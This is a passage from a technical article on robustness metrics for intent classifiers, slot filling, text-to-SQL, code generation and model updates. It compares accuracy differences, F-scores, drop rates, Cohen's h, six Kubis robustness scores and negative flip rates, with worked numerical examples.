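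The intent results for speech errors fit the same pattern. At an accuracy of 0.88, the classifier was right on roughly 2,620 of the original utterances and wrong on 350. About 7% of the right intents and 15% of the wrong ones changed. Nearly a third of the wrong ones that changed became right. These rates resemble those of the compressed model, but the classifier had seven times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to repair. Cancellation is therefore a bigger danger on tasks that the system often gets wrong.

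Dutta and colleagues count only switches between right and wrong answers. They leave out changes from one wrong answer to another because free-text answers seldom match word for word, so including them would inflate the count, and because users may not care which wrong answer they get. On multiple-choice tasks, including these changes would have raised their counts by 19% on one benchmark and 43% on another. The argument about users is weaker for a voice assistant, where other software acts on the output. Kubis and colleagues point out that a change from one wrong label to another can disrupt the components that receive it. For example, if a classifier usually mislabels a request for an alarm as `set_timer`, a later rule might correct the label to `set_alarm` whenever the utterance contains "wake". The user then gets the alarm despite the usual mistake, but not if the classifier returns `create_event`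 instead.

### Precision, recall and F-scores

F-scores depend on the number of true positives, false positives and false negatives for each label. A true positive is a sample that the system correctly gives the label, a false positive is a sample that it wrongly gives the label, and a false negative is a sample that should have received the label but didn't. False positives lower precision, and false negatives lower recall.

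Kubis and colleagues worked out how each kind of change moves these quantities, both for the label that the system returned before the perturbation (old) and for the one it returned afterwards (new):

| Change | Label | True positives | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CI | old, right | down | same | up | down | down |
| CI | new, wrong | same | up | same | down | same |
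| ID | old, wrong | same | down | same | up | same |
| ID | new, wrong | same | up | same | down | same |
| IC | old, wrong | same | down | same | up | same |
| IC | new, right | up | same | down | up | up |

If the alarm request goes from `set_alarm` to `create_event`, for example, `set_alarm` loses a true positive and gains a false negative, while `create_event` gains a false positive. Precision usually falls for both labels, but a label without false positives keeps a precision of 1 when it loses one of several true positives, and a label without true positives keeps a precision of 0 when it gains a false positive.

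Each kind of change moves some of these quantities in one direction and leaves others unchanged. When one wrong label replaces another, the precision of the first label rises and that of the second falls. Kubis and colleagues conclude that differences in F-score are hard to interpret. The difficulty depends on how the tester combines the labels.

Micro-averaging adds up the counts for all labels before computing precision and recall. When every input has one label and the system returns one, each error produces one false positive, for the label returned, and one false negative, for the label missed. The two totals are equal, so precision, recall and F1 all equal accuracy, as *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) derives. Reporting micro-averaged F1 beside accuracy for intents or domains therefore adds no information. If a perturbation changes one wrong label to another, a false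 positive moves between labels but the total stays the same, so the score does not change.

Slots are different because a system can omit them or invent extra ones. In Jurafsky and Martin's appointment request, a wrong time gave an F1 of 2/3 and a missing time gave 0.8. A perturbation that makes the system drop the wrong time therefore raises F1, although the command is still wrong and has no more correct slots than before. The higher score may be reasonable, since an assistant can ask for a missing time, but few readers would guess from it that the system had only dropped a wrong slot.

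Macro-averaged F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with three classes and 80 correct answers out of 100. Micro-averaged F1 is 80.0%, but macro-averaged F1 is 75.7% because the system finds only half of the examples in one class.

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) writes the F1 of one label in a form that makes the effect of a changed error easy to calculate:

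F1 = 2 × correct / (times returned + times expected)

When one label is rare, replacing one wrong answer with another can raise or lower the macro-averaged F1. Suppose a test set has three intents. The system returns `create_event` 100 times, the test set expects it 100 times, and 90 of the answers are correct, so its F1 is 0.90. For the rare intent `set_timer`, the corresponding numbers are 5, 5 and 4, so its F1 is 0.80. If the system's answer to one request that should give `set_alarm` changes from `create_event` to `set_timer`, the F1 of `create_event` rises to 0.905 and that of `set_timer` drops to 0.727, so the macro-average falls by 0.023. If the answer had instead changed from `set_timer` to `create_event`, from the same starting counts, the macro-average would have risen by 0.028.

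The name "macro F1" is also ambiguous. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use. One averages the F1 scores of the labels, and the other averages precision and recall across labels before combining them. The results can differ by as much as 0.5, so a tester has to use the same formula before and after the perturbation.

### The performance drop rate

A loss of five points matters more to a system that started at 10% accuracy than to one that started at 90%. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, therefore measured the loss relative to the starting score:

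performance drop rate = 1 − (total score after / total score before)

If every answer scores 1 or 0, this equals (CI − IC)/(CC + CI), which is the accuracy loss divided by the original accuracy. Improvements still offset harmful changes, and a change from one wrong answer to another still has no effect.

Zhu and colleagues searched for the changes to a model's instructions that would reduce its performance most, so they had less reason to worry about improvements. But some averages became hard to use when they took instructions that had harmed one model and tried them on another. One combination of attack and models had a mean drop rate of −1.39 with a standard deviation of 5.67, where a negative value means performance improved. The drop rate can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit, so a few cases with a starting score close to zero can dominate the mean.

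In *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) examined the drop rate for ordinary variations such as typos and paraphrases, which can raise a model's score as well as lower it. They computed the drop rate for each question by comparing the score on the original wording with the average score on its variants. A rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives a drop rate of −7, while the reverse change gives 0.875. When both scores are 0, they set the drop rate to 0. When only the original score is 0, the drop rate is undefined because the formula divides by the original score.

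The asymmetry arises only when answers can get partial scores or when the original question's score is averaged over several runs. In Ackerman and colleagues' experiments, each original answer scored 0 or 1, so a starting score of 0.1 couldn't occur. Undefined values were the more serious problem there, because the drop rate is undefined for every question that the model got wrong in its original wording and right in some variant. Leaving these values out, as earlier studies had done, discards all the improvements but none of the declines.

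### Cohen's h

Ackerman and colleagues proposed a different measure, Cohen's h, which statisticians use to compare two proportions. They divided it by π so that it runs from −1 to 1:

h = [ψ(score after) − ψ(score before)] / π, where ψ(x) = 2 arcsin(√x)

A positive value means the score improved. Swapping the two scores changes only the sign, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives 0.5 and the reverse gives −0.5. The formula gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1, where they are easier to detect statistically. A fall from 1.0 to 0.8 gives about −0.295, but a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 gives only about −0.141. Ackerman and colleagues also averaged the absolute value of h, which ignores the direction of each change.

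With one perturbed variant per input, both scores are 0 or 1, and the formula becomes much simpler. Since ψ(0) = 0 and ψ(1) = π, h can only be −1, 0 or 1:

| Case | h | Absolute h | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CI | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| IC | 1 | 1 | undefined |
| ID | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IS | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging each column over the test set gives:

- mean h = (IC − CI) / N
- mean absolute h = (IC + CI) / N
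- mean drop rate over the defined cases = CI / (N − IC)

In this setting, mean h equals the accuracy difference. Mean absolute h is the share of answers that switched between right and wrong, which Dutta and colleagues also counted. Readers can calculate CI and IC from these two values, which is a good reason to report them together. The mean drop rate can rise when a system corrects more answers. If a system makes 10 harmful changes in 100 samples and no improvements, its drop rate is 0.10. If it also turns 10 wrong answers into right ones, the rate rises to 0.11 because the calculation excludes improved samples from the denominator.

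None of the three means depends on how many errors changed. The systems below each have an accuracy of 80% both before and after the perturbation, on 100 samples:

| System | CC | CI | IC | ID | IS | Mean h | Mean absolute h | Mean drop rate | Outcomes that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 70 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 20 |
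| C | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Absolute h separates B from A, but none of the means separates C from A, even though every wrong answer in C changed. The six scores that Kubis and colleagues built from the five cases can separate C from A.

Cohen's h also has conventional labels for its size, which Ackerman and colleagues count as an advantage over the drop rate. After division by π, the boundary between "very small" and "small" is about 0.064. For the speech errors, mean absolute h for intents is 192/2,974, or 0.065, just above that boundary. But whether 65 switches per 1,000 requests is a small number depends on what the requests do, which the labels don't take into account.

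### The 2024 results

Ackerman and colleagues tested seven models with between 11 and 70 billion parameters. All are now much weaker than current models, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The tests used three datasets: PopQA, which has factual questions about people, books and countries; BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage; and a set of statements that the model had to label as abusive or not. Each original question or statement had several variants, made by changes such as adding typos, changing case or paraphrasing.

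Mean h was never below −0.07 for any model on any dataset, which suggests that the variations did little harm, but mean absolute h ranged from 0.04 to 0.18. Llama3-70B's accuracy on PopQA fell from 0.37 to 0.33, with a mean h of −0.04 and a mean absolute h of 0.15. If each question had one variant, those means would imply that 9.5% of answers went from right to wrong and 5.5% from wrong to right. These percentages are only rough estimates, because h is not a simple difference when a question has several variants.

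The choice between the two means can reverse a conclusion. For the same model on PopQA, typos and other superficial changes lowered accuracy more than paraphrasing did (to 0.32, compared with 0.34), but paraphrasing changed more answers (absolute h was 0.15, compared with 0.12). Ackerman and colleagues write that paraphrasing caused the larger performance drop on all three datasets, but on PopQA this is true only of absolute h.

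The published figures don't reflect changes from one wrong answer to another, such as naming a different wrong author. This matters little on two of the datasets, where each question has only two possible answers. A model that is wrong both before and after the perturbation must have given the same answer each time, unless it returned something invalid. The omission matters more on PopQA, where questions have many possible wrong answers and Llama3-70B got 63% of the original questions wrong.

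### When different measures agree

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that the choice of measure matters little and that robustness largely follows from being good at a task. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, in 24 configurations that varied the wording, the number of worked examples in the prompt, random noise and the randomness of sampling. Their main measure, output consistency, is the share of examples for which all 24 outputs agree. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in output consistency. They also computed the standard deviation of each example's scores and the performance drop rate, and found similar trends.

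The agreement between those two additional measures follows from their formulas. The mean drop rate treats each configuration in turn as the original and averages the results. Suppose that a model answers an example correctly in a share p of the configurations. The original is then right with frequency p, and a share 1 − p of the answers compared with it are wrong, each giving a drop rate of 1. If undefined values drop out and two wrong answers count as 0, the mean drop rate is p(1 − p). The standard deviation of the same scores is √(p(1 − p)), the square root of the mean drop rate, so the two measures must rank the examples in the same order. Both are zero when the model is always right or always wrong, and highest when it is right half the time.

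This symmetry also makes a discrepancy in the paper harmless. Its printed formula divides the original score by the perturbed score, the reverse of what Zhu and colleagues do. If a single configuration were always the original, the printed formula would count improvements as drops and be undefined for harmful changes. When every configuration takes a turn as the original, both formulas give p(1 − p). IBM's *Natural Robustness metric* (2025) has a similar discrepancy, but no symmetry corrects it. The documentation describes scores near 1 as robust, but the formula gives the share of perturbations that changed the response, which is 0 for a perfectly stable model. Calculating the score by hand for a system that never changes its answers is a quick way to catch such errors.

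Output consistency compares the answers themselves, so it could in principle disagree with the other two measures. An example is stable under all three measures if the model is always right, and unstable if it is only sometimes right. The measures can differ only when the model is wrong in every configuration but gives different wrong answers, which is the changed error again. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that consistent failure can hide such differences. The measures should therefore agree closely when models are rarely wrong in every configuration, or when a task has only two answers, as BoolQ does.

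The correlation with accuracy is partly arithmetic too. If each question has one right answer, two different outputs can't both be right, so every changed output involves at least one error. A system with 97% accuracy before and after a perturbation can change at most 6% of its outputs, whereas one with 45% accuracy could change all of them. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) derives the general limit: with K versions of each question, the share of questions whose output changes can't exceed K times the error rate. Average accuracy on the datasets in Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' study ranged from 0.45 to 0.97, and over such a wide range almost any measure that depends on errors will correlate with accuracy.

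Arithmetic is only part of the explanation, however. Models also seem to answer more consistently on questions that are easy for them. With 24 configurations and 97% accuracy, the limit guarantees consistent answers on only 28% of examples, but the models were consistent on between 81% and 94% of examples in the easiest dataset. Ok and colleagues reordered the options of multiple-choice questions for 41 versions of models on 12 benchmarks. They found a correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and the share of questions whose answer changed, and the relationship persisted where the limit guaranteed no consistency.

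A model with very low accuracy can look stable because its score has little room to fall. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues include results from a separate benchmark of questions about tables, which measures robustness by how little the score on each example varies. On one of its datasets, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of the 14 models, 0.04, and the highest robustness, 0.63.

Accuracy is also a poor substitute for a robustness test when systems are about equally accurate, which is often when a developer most needs one. In Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' results, two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, scored within a point of each other on BoolQ, but their output consistency was 78% and 56%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues found that training can raise accuracy and instability together. The instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 12B scored 78.5% on a multiple-choice benchmark,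 and the version without that training scored 58.5%. When Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text, the tuned version lost an average of 40.7 points on its worst-affected tenth of questions, while the other lost 24.5. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to measure robustness less as models improve. Their evidence supports this for comparing easy tasks with hard ones, but not for choosing between two models on the same task.

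## Six robustness scores built from the five cases

A change from a correct output to an incorrect one counts against a system under any definition of robustness, but the other two kinds of change are open to interpretation. Kubis and colleagues count a change from one incorrect output to another as either negative or irrelevant, and a change from incorrect to correct as negative, irrelevant or positive. Combining the two options for the first with the three for the second gives six scores.

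A change from one incorrect output to another doesn't affect accuracy, but it can disrupt software that uses the output. An incorrect-to-correct change can count in the system's favour because it gives the user what they wanted, or against the system because it shows that the output depends on a misheard word that should have made no difference. A tester who only wants to know about damage can leave out incorrect-to-correct changes.

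### The six formulas

All six scores use only the samples whose text changed, those with h(s) ≠ r(s). In this section, N is the number of these samples, so N = CC + CI + IC + ID + IS.

| Score | Changed errors (ID) | Incorrect-to-correct changes (IC) | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| R123 | negative | negative | (CC + IS) / N |
| R13 | irrelevant | negative | CC / (CC + CI + IC) |
| R12 | negative | irrelevant | (CC + IS) / (N − IC) |
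| R1 | irrelevant | irrelevant | CC / (CC + CI) |
| R123+ | negative | positive | (CC + IS + IC) / N |
| R13+ | irrelevant | positive | (CC + IC) / (CC + CI + IC) |

The digits in a score's name show which changes affect it: 1 for correct-to-incorrect changes, 2 for changed errors and 3 for incorrect-to-correct changes. A plus sign means incorrect-to-correct changes count in the system's favour. Every score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the system is more robust.

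Each score is the fraction of relevant samples that pass. A sample passes if its outcome stayed the same. In the two scores with a plus sign, it also passes if its outcome went from wrong to right.

When changed errors are treated as irrelevant, the formulas remove unchanged errors as well, so R13, R1 and R13+ cover only samples that the system got right at least once. If Kubis and colleagues had removed only the changed errors, repeated errors would raise a system's score and changed errors would not lower it, so a system could score higher by being wrong more often.

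The formulas are easier to compare when they show the failures:

- 1 − R123 = (CI + IC + ID) / N
- 1 − R13 = (CI + IC) / (CC + CI + IC)
- 1 − R12 = (CI + ID) / (N − IC)
- 1 − R1 = CI / (CC + CI)
- 1 − R123+ = (CI + ID) / N
- 1 − R13+ = CI / (CC + CI + IC)

R1 and R13+ count the same failures and differ only in the denominator, as do R12 and R123+. "Positive" therefore means only that an improvement counts as one more pass, worth as much as a stable correct case. It doesn't cancel a failure.

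R123, R12 and R123+ separate the two systems that accuracy, Cohen's h and the drop rate could not. Both systems have 80 stable correct cases and 20 errors. The three scores are 1 for the system that repeats all 20 errors and 0.80 for the one that changes them all. The other three, R13, R1 and R13+, are 1 for both.

### A worked example: intents and speech recognition errors

The FastSpeech intent results had 228 changes (CI = 176, IC = 16, ID = 36). Kubis and colleagues also report the six scores. They don't report N, CC or IS, but these can be calculated from the numbers they do report.

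R123 is 0.8017, so 228/N must be 0.1983, which gives N = 1,150. (With 1,149 or 1,151 samples, R123 would round to 0.8016 or 0.8019.) R1 is 0.8283, and CC/(CC + 176) has that value only when CC = 849. That leaves 1,150 − 849 − 228 = 73 unchanged errors. To check the quality of the synthetic speech, Kubis and colleagues drew a random 10% of the FastSpeech samples whose text had changed. They drew 115 texts, which also supports N = 1,150.

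The five counts reproduce all six published scores:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R123 | (849 + 73) / 1,150 | 0.8017 |
| R13 | 849 / (849 + 176 + 16) | 0.8156 |
| R12 | (849 + 73) / (1,150 − 16) | 0.8131 |
| R1 | 849 / (849 + 176) | 0.8283 |
| R123+ | (849 + 73 + 16) / 1,150 | 0.8157 |
| R13+ | (849 + 16) / (849 + 176 + 16) | 0.8309 |

The strictest and most lenient scores are only 2.9 points apart, because three-quarters of the changes were from right to wrong and all six scores count those as failures.

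### What the denominator includes

The recogniser returned 1,824 of the 2,974 test utterances unchanged. The classifier gives the same output for the same text, so its output for these utterances can't change. Including them would raise R123 from 0.802 to (1,824 + 922)/2,974 = 0.923.

Both numbers are useful. The lower one is the chance that an intent survives when the recogniser has altered the text. The higher one is the chance that it survives back transcription overall, so it also depends on how often the recogniser makes a mistake. But a reader who saw 0.92 in one paper and 0.80 in another could mistake one system for two very different ones, so a report should give N and the size of the whole test set next to the score.

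The accuracy difference depends on the denominator in the same way. Of the 1,150 altered texts, the classifier got 1,025 right before the alteration (89.1%) and 865 right after it (75.2%), a loss of 13.9 points. Over the whole test set, the loss was 5.4 points.

The tester also has to decide what counts as an altered text. Some of the harmful recognition errors that Kubis and colleagues list involve a missing full stop at the end. If another recogniser made the same errors and also dropped every final full stop, with no effect on the intents, a character-by-character comparison would count all 2,974 texts as altered. R123 would rise to 0.923 although no outcome had changed. Removing punctuation before the comparison would avoid this, but the tester would then miss any harm that changes in punctuation do cause.

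### How the scores relate to one another

Unchanged errors raise R123, R12 and R123+ (unless the score is already 1) and have no effect on the other three. Suppose the tester added 1,150 sentences in a language the classifier had never seen, and the classifier gave each one the same wrong intent before and after perturbation. R123 would rise from 0.802 to 0.901, while R13 would stay at 0.816. A high R123 can therefore come from a test set that is too hard for the system.

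R123 has the compensating advantage that a tester can calculate it without expected outcomes, because its numerator, CC + IS, is the number of samples with b = a. It is therefore the only one of the six scores that works on unlabelled requests from real users, and a faulty expected outcome can't distort it. R12 and R123+ need the expected outcome only to identify improvements.

The three ways of treating improvements always produce the same order:

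- R123 ≤ R12 ≤ R123+
- R13 ≤ R1 ≤ R13+

Moving from "negative" to "irrelevant" removes failures from the denominator, which can't lower the score. Moving from "irrelevant" to "positive" adds the same number to the numerator and denominator of a fraction that is at most 1, which can't lower it either. If there are no improvements, the three scores in each line are equal.

There is no fixed order between the two lines. R123 is a weighted mean of R13 and the share of persistent errors that stayed the same:

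R123 = w × R13 + (1 − w) × IS / (IS + ID), where w = (CC + CI + IC) / N

In the FastSpeech example, w is 0.905 and IS/(IS + ID) is 73/109, or 0.670, so R123 = 0.905 × 0.816 + 0.095 × 0.670 = 0.802. R123 falls below R13 exactly when IS/(IS + ID) is smaller than R13, as it is here. An R123 well below R13 means that the system's mistakes are less stable than the rest of its output.

All six scores are 1 for any system whose outcomes never change, provided that it gets at least one sample right. This includes a system that returns `set_alarm` for every request, so none of the scores can replace accuracy.

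R1 can also mislead when comparing systems, because each system is scored only on the sentences it originally got right. A poor system that gets only ten easy sentences right, and still gets all ten right after perturbation, has an R1 of 1. A better system may have an R1 of 0.9 because it also gets hard sentences right at first, then gets some of them wrong after perturbation. Recalculating R1 on the sentences that both systems originally got right makes the comparison fairer.

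### When the scores disagree about which system is better

Take two new invented systems, again called A and B, each with 100 altered samples:

| | CC | CI | IC | IS | ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| System B | 72 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

Systems A and B both have an accuracy of 80% before perturbation. After perturbation, A loses ten right answers, corrects ten errors and repeats its remaining errors exactly. B loses only eight right answers, but it corrects none of its 20 original errors, and 15 of them change into different errors.

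| Measure | System A | System B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 0 | −8 points | A |
| R123 | 0.800 | 0.770 | A |
| R12 | 0.889 | 0.770 | A |
| R123+ | 0.900 | 0.770 | A |
| R13 | 0.778 | 0.900 | B |
| R1 | 0.875 | 0.900 | B |
| R13+ | 0.889 | 0.900 | B |

B does better on the scores that ignore changed errors, because those scores leave out the samples that show its main fault. A does better on the others because all of its persistent errors stay the same. The counts alone don't determine which system is more robust, since that depends on whether changed errors matter for the intended use. A tester who picks the score after seeing the results can make either system look more robust.

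### R13+ and the accuracy difference

Kubis and colleagues describe R13+ as the counterpart of the accuracy difference. Both measures count harmful changes against the system and improvements for it, and neither counts changed errors, but they rank A and B in opposite orders.

The reason is clearest when R13+ is set beside the accuracy that the system retained, which is 1 minus the drop rate:

- R13+ = samples right after / samples right at least once
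- retained accuracy = samples right after / samples right before

System A is right on 80 samples before perturbation and 80 after, so it retains all of its accuracy. But it is right at least once on 90 samples, so its R13+ is only 80/90. The ten repaired samples count in both the numerator and the denominator, so they can't make up for the ten that A lost, and R13+ reaches 1 only when there are no harmful changes.

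In the FastSpeech results, R1, which excludes the 16 improvements, is 0.828. Counting them as positive raises the score by only 0.3 points, to an R13+ of 0.831. Letting them cancel harmful changes would give a retained accuracy of 0.844, 1.6 points above R1.

R13+ can therefore fairly be called a "counterpart" to the accuracy difference in how it sorts the cases, but neither measure can replace the other. R13+ has the advantage that improvements do little to hide harmful changes. Someone who needs to know how many more requests will fail still needs the accuracy difference.

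### Choosing a score by what uses the output

Kubis and colleagues match each score to a situation, mostly according to what happens to the output next:

| Situation | Score |
|---|---|
| The tester evaluates the language understanding system on its own | R13+ |
| Later software behaves correctly whenever it receives a correct outcome | R123+ |
| Later software relies on the outcome whether it is right or wrong | R123 |
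| A later component corrects wrong outcomes | R12 |
| One system handles both typed and spoken requests | R13 or R123 |
| A team monitors updates to the speech recogniser | R1 |

The choice between R123+ and R123 depends on whether a right answer can do harm. Suppose a system always returns alarm times an hour late for users in one country, and a later component subtracts the hour. If a misheard word happens to produce the right time, the later component makes it wrong. The improvement is then a failure for the user, as R123 assumes. Kubis and colleagues consider it common in industry for software to depend on a system's outcomes whether or not they are right, as other programs usually process the results further.

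R12 suits a corrector, such as a rule that changes a mistaken `set_timer` to `set_alarm`. Changed errors can make such a rule fail, so R12 counts them, but it leaves out improvements because they need no correction. R12 and R123+ will often be close, since they count the same failures. For the FastSpeech intents, they were 0.813 and 0.816.

R123 and R13 suit comparisons of typed and spoken input because neither version is the natural starting point when a user types a request one day and says it the next. They are the only two of the six scores that stay the same when "before" and "after" are swapped, since they penalise changes in both directions equally. R123 is the better choice if later software also reacts to the particular wrong outcome.

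R1 is recommended for monitoring a speech recogniser, but it can fall when the recogniser improves. Kubis and colleagues say that R1 tracks the volume of samples that speech recognition turns incorrect, but it is a proportion of the altered samples, and a new recogniser alters a different set. Suppose the old recogniser alters 1,000 texts. The system was right on 900 of the originals and gets 100 of those wrong after the change, so R1 is 0.889. An improved recogniser alters only 500 texts. The system was right on 450 of the originals and gets 80 of those wrong, so R1 drops to 0.822 although there are fewer harmful changes. R1 drops because the easy sentences now come through unaltered and leave the calculation, so the ones that remain are harder.

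The published slot results show the same effect on a smaller scale. The two speech synthesisers led to almost the same number of harmful changes, 507 and 509, but R1 was 0.402 for one and 0.438 for the other, which had altered more texts. A team that monitors updates should therefore also report CI divided by the size of the whole test set, which stays fixed between versions.

### A cost for each case

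The six scores count every change as a full failure or as none. A more general method gives each kind of change its own cost, with stable cases costing nothing:

average cost = (cost of CI × CI + cost of IC × IC + cost of ID × ID) / N

If harmful changes, improvements and changed errors all cost 1, the average cost is 1 − R123. If improvements cost 0 and the other two changes cost 1, it is 1 − R123+. If harmful changes cost 1, improvements −1 and changed errors 0, it is the accuracy difference with its sign reversed. The negative cost allows improvements to cancel harmful changes, and none of the six scores uses a negative cost. The four scores other than R123 and R123+ also leave some samples out of the denominator, so their general form gives each case a cost and a weight of 0 or 1 that determines whether the case counts in the denominator.

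In *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) used costs of this kind for a different problem, deciding when a newer classifier's labels should replace those an old classifier gave to a large collection of images. They gave a positive cost to replacing a right label with a wrong one, a negative cost to the reverse, and zero to replacing one wrong label with another. Their rule changes a label only if the new one is more probable than the old by a factor greater than the ratio of the two costs. For example, if breaking a right label is ten times as bad as repairing a wrong one is good, the new label must be more than ten times as probable as the old. They justify unequal costs with the example of a photo collection, where a user whose searches have stopped working takes little comfort in higher average accuracy.

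Penalties can also show how much the choice between two systems depends on a value judgement. If each harmful change adds a penalty of c, each improvement subtracts 1, and changed errors are ignored, system A's penalty per sample is (10c − 10)/100 and system B's is 8c/100. These are equal at c = 5, so B is better if a harmful change is more than five times as bad as an improvement is good. If each changed error adds a penalty of d, B's penalty per sample rises by 15d/100 and the break-even point becomes c = 5 + 7.5d. With d = 1, B is better only if c is greater than 12.5.

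Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, object to setting d to zero because users may have learned to deal with a model's familiar mistakes, and a new mistake in the same place disrupts their way of coping. Their argument concerns updates to language models, but it also applies to an assistant whose owner has learned to rephrase one request that it always gets wrong. Neither paper measures how much harm this disruption does, and the harm probably varies a great deal between products.

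Since the five cases don't rank errors by severity, a tester may also want to assign penalties to particular pairs of expected and actual outcomes, so that unlocking the front door by mistake is penalized more than setting the wrong timer. Each added penalty has to be justified. It helps to set the penalties before running the test and to report how much they could change before a different system was preferred, as with the threshold of five above.

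### The same ratios in text-to-SQL

*Dr.Spider* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a robustness benchmark for systems that turn questions into database queries, with 17 kinds of perturbation and about 15,000 pairs of examples. One of its measures, relative robustness accuracy, is the number of examples that a system gets right both before and after the perturbation, divided by the number it gets right before. In terms of the five cases, this is CC/(CC + CI), the same ratio as R1.

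The match is exact for the nine kinds of perturbation that reword the question. The other eight change the expected query, for example by renaming a database column or by asking for the "8 youngest winners" instead of the "3 youngest winners". The correct queries before and after the perturbation then differ, so the b = a test in the original definition of R1 can't identify the stable correct cases. The ratio still makes sense if the tester compares each query with its own reference.

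The benchmark's best-known result uses a different measure, the performance drop rate. Chang and colleagues report that even the most robust model's performance dropped by 14.0%, which they calculated from its average accuracies of 76.6% before perturbation and 65.9% after. Improvements offset harmful changes in this rate, so for any single perturbation it can understate 1 − R1, the share of right answers that the system lost.

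One comparison uses 304 questions that imply a column by mentioning a value, such as asking about students who "don't own cats" without using the word "pets". T5-3B, a language model trained for the task, had an accuracy of 66.1% before the rewording and 50.0% after, a relative drop of 24.4%. Its relative robustness accuracy was 68.7%, meaning that it lost 31.3% of the answers it had originally got right. The counts that fit these percentages are 138 stable correct cases, 63 harmful changes and 14 improvements. A version of the model that also received matching entries from the database had a relative robustness accuracy of 78.1%, which implies that harmful changes fell to 46 while improvements stayed at 14.

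### Code generation

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, tested models that write computer programs, and judged each program by running it. They altered the prompts in more than 30 ways, such as adding typos to the description or renaming a function. Two of their measures resemble the scores above. With one altered version of each prompt and one program per prompt, they become:

- Robust Drop = (CI − IC) / (CC + CI)
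- Robust Relative = (CI + IC) / (number of prompts)

Robust Drop is the same as the performance drop rate. Like R13, Robust Relative counts improvements as failures, which Wang and colleagues call arguable, and ignores changes from one faulty program to another. But its denominator, unlike R13's, includes prompts that the model fails both times. A weak model therefore scores well on Robust Relative partly because it has few right answers to lose.

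In the standard setting, the researchers made five random versions for each kind of alteration. They counted a harmful change if any version of a previously solved prompt failed, and an improvement if any version of a previously failed prompt succeeded. When they altered the descriptions in HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the older model GPT-J had the lowest Robust Relative score (lower is better), at 11.0%, and the largest CodeGen model trained further on Python had the highest, at 35.4%. GPT-J therefore appears about three times as robust, but it solved only 20 of the original problems, while the CodeGen model solved 50.

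The published totals imply that GPT-J solved between 22 and 24 problems in at least one version, and the CodeGen model between 65 and 79. These counts correspond to the denominator of R13. The share of these problems whose result changed is 75% to 82% for GPT-J and 73% to 89% for CodeGen. The ranges overlap, so these figures no longer show an advantage for GPT-J.

Wang and colleagues also found that Robust Relative rose with model size, from an average of 27.9% to 35.9% for one family of CodeGen models, and suggested that larger models may overfit. This is weak evidence of overfitting, because the larger model also solved more problems and so had more answers that could change. Robust Drop, which accounts for this, rose with size on HumanEval for two of the four groups of alterations and fell for the other two.

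### Model updates

The five cases still apply when a developer replaces the model and keeps the input the same, if b is the old model's output and a is the new one's. Every test sample then belongs in the denominator, since there is no altered text to select by.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call a correct-to-incorrect change a negative flip. Their negative flip rate is CI/N, the share of all samples that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. It is easy to confuse with 1 − R1, which divides CI by the number of samples the old model got right. In one example, two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values both had an accuracy of 78.3% but disagreed on 10.4% of images. If half of the disagreements were negative flips, as Yan and colleagues assume, the negative flip rate was 5.2% and 1 − R1 was 6.6%. The gap widens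 as the old model's accuracy falls. At an accuracy of 20%, a negative flip rate of 5% would correspond to a 1 − R1 of 25%.

They also define a relative negative flip rate, which divides the ordinary rate by the product of the old model's accuracy and the new model's error rate. This equals (1 − R1) divided by the new error rate. It is 1 when the new model is as likely to fail on samples the old model got right as on any other sample.

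Other researchers divide by different groups of samples:

- *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) defines backward trust compatibility as CC/(CC + CI), which has the form of R1. *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026) gives the same definition under the name of backward compatibility.
- The 2020 paper adds backward error compatibility, the share of the new model's errors on samples that the old model also got wrong, or (ID + IS)/(CI + ID + IS).
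- *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) defines negative flip impact as the negative flip rate divided by the new error rate, or CI/(CI + ID + IS). This is 1 minus backward error compatibility.
- Echterhoff and colleagues extend the negative flip rate to every new output that is both wrong and different from the old one. This gives (CI + ID)/N, which is 1 − R123+.

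Backward error compatibility compensates for a weakness of R1 when models are very accurate. Suppose the old model is right on 900 of 1,000 samples and the new one on 991, with all nine of its errors among those 900. R1 is 0.99, which looks excellent, but all nine errors are new to users, so backward error compatibility is 0. However, it counts an error as old even if the new model gives a different wrong label, so developers whose post-processing rules depend on the particular wrong label couldn't use it to detect that change.

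### Challenges to a language model's answer

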